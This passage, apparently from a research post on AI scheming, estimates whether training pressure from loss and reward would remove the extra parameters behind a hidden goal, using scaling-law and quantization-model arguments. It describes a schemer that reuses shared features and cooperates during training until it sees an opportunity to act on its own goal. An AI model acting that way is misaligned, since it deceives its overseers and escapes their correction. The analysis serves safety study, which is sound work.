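Training could also favour simplicity for reasons unrelated to loss. Carlsmith discusses evidence that randomly chosen parameters are more likely to implement simple functions than complicated ones, which would favour simple algorithms before training begins, though he hasn't investigated this in depth. If this is right, S_N leaves out part of the preference for simplicity, possibly most of it.

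### Sharing parameters with prediction

The loss rises even less if the second function reuses what the network has already learned. Suppose a hidden policy uses 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters, but 95% of those still help prediction as much as they would without the policy. Then the diverted fraction f is 0.05%, and the loss rises by about 0.000008 nats instead of 0.00016.

A schemer would have plenty to reuse, since it has to understand what its trainers reward whatever its own goal. Complicated behaviour can therefore come from a small addition, much as the multilingual models handled extra languages largely with parameters they already used. Carlsmith also notes that a schemer could store its decision to do well in training, but might have to check repeatedly whether it can safely act on its own goals. Much of the burden of scheming could then be computation, which a parameter count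 doesn't measure.

Sharing also changes which parameters training can remove. Training maintains the shared features because they improve prediction, so only the connections that use them for a second function are under pressure to be removed. But training also keeps adjusting the shared features to improve prediction. If nothing in training rewards the second function, nothing keeps its connections matched to the features as they change. A function that shares most of its parameters may therefore need very few additional parameters but also be easy to break by accident.

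### Which abilities would a slightly smaller network lose?

An average rise of 0.00016 nats could mean that every prediction gets very slightly worse, or that a few get much worse. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a theory that leads to the second outcome. They suppose that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th most common quantum is needed on a fraction p_k of tokens, they assume

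p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the fractions add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the token from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of approximately

L = a + (b − a)/(αζ(α+1)) × n^(−α)

If each quantum takes C parameters, a network with N parameters can learn about N/C of them. Substituting this for n gives a power law in N with exponent α, like the parameter term in the additive form. A network that loses 1% of its capacity loses the rarest 1% of the quanta it had learned.

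If each lost quantum had been saving 1 nat on the tokens that needed it, a rise of 0.00016 nats in the average loss would mean that the loss rose by 1 nat on about one token in 6,000 and stayed the same on the rest. A developer might see no change on common tests, even though the model had completely lost some obscure facts or rarely used skills.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 separate problems, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each problem the network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Wider networks solved more problems, roughly starting with the most frequent. Performance on a single problem improved abruptly at a certain size, but the average loss fell smoothly. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, perhaps because the random starting parameters affected which problems a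 network learned.

The pattern is less clear in real language. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues infer that most tokens depend on several quanta, though they acknowledge that knowledge may not come in discrete pieces. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) also breaks the average loss down by token, and considers whether the power law comes from the general dynamics of training, from a power law on each token, or, as its title suggests, from different tokens being learned at different scales.

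The theory also suggests a limit to how small a difference in loss training can act on. In Carlsmith's example of a trillion-parameter model, a goal that saves a million parameters would lower the loss by 1.1 to 1.2 × 10^−8 nats. If the freed parameters held a quantum that lowered the loss by 1 nat each time it was needed, the model would need it on about one token in 90 million, or some 170,000 times in 15 trillion tokens. That could be enough to learn from. Saving the 50 parameters for a pointer to a concept would lower the loss by about 6 × 10^−13 nats, which corresponds to only nine tokens in the whole training set, and nine examples would give gradient descent almost no signal.

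This limit comes from the amount of data, not from what developers can detect. It is only a rough guide, since 50 parameters might slightly improve predictions on many tokens instead of storing one rare skill. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds disagreed most about infrequent tokens and content words, which is consistent with rare knowledge being the least reliably learned.

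### Selection by reward

Pretraining scaling laws predict average loss on text. Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring attempts at tasks more likely. The same missing capacity could affect task scores much more or much less than it affects average loss, depending on which abilities the tasks require.

Scaling studies of reinforcement learning don't yet give a replacement for S_N. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate on tasks as a curve that rises with compute towards a ceiling, for a fixed model and training data. The ceiling depends on the training method, but the formula has no term for the number of parameters.

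*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) varied model size on mathematical reasoning tasks. Larger models learned more from the same compute and the same number of examples, but this advantage levelled off as size increased. If it levels off for frontier models too, losing 1% of the parameters would hardly slow their learning during reinforcement learning. But the study again compares separate models, so it doesn't show whether training would remove a second function from any one of them.

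*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size follows a power law in training compute. It also describes earlier work that measured performance by the least compute needed to reach a given score, because the scores changed unevenly. This is much like measuring a loss of parameters in pretraining by the equivalent number of tokens. If a developer had chosen the best model size for a fixed compute budget, and compute was proportional to model size times the amount of training, losing 1% of the parameters would again be equivalent to losing about 1% of the compute. In practice, pretraining has usually fixed the model's size already. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats size as competing with search, learning and feedback for the budget.

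Reward can also be less sensitive than loss to small differences. In one common method, the model tries each problem several times and training compares the scores. If every attempt gets the same score, that problem contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time will get all of 16 attempts right in about 85% of cases, so most of its practice on such problems gives no signal. In pretraining, by contrast, any increase in the probability of the right token lowers the loss.

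Reward, however, acts strongly on behaviour. Carlsmith points out that a schemer which sabotages its work during training gives up some reward by definition, so training will push against it. A schemer that cooperates until it sees an opportunity avoids this penalty. Its hidden goal gives it a reason to seek a high score, so the parameters behind that goal may help it earn reward. The calculation based on a diverted fraction would then not apply, because it assumes that the diverted parameters contribute nothing to what training selects for.
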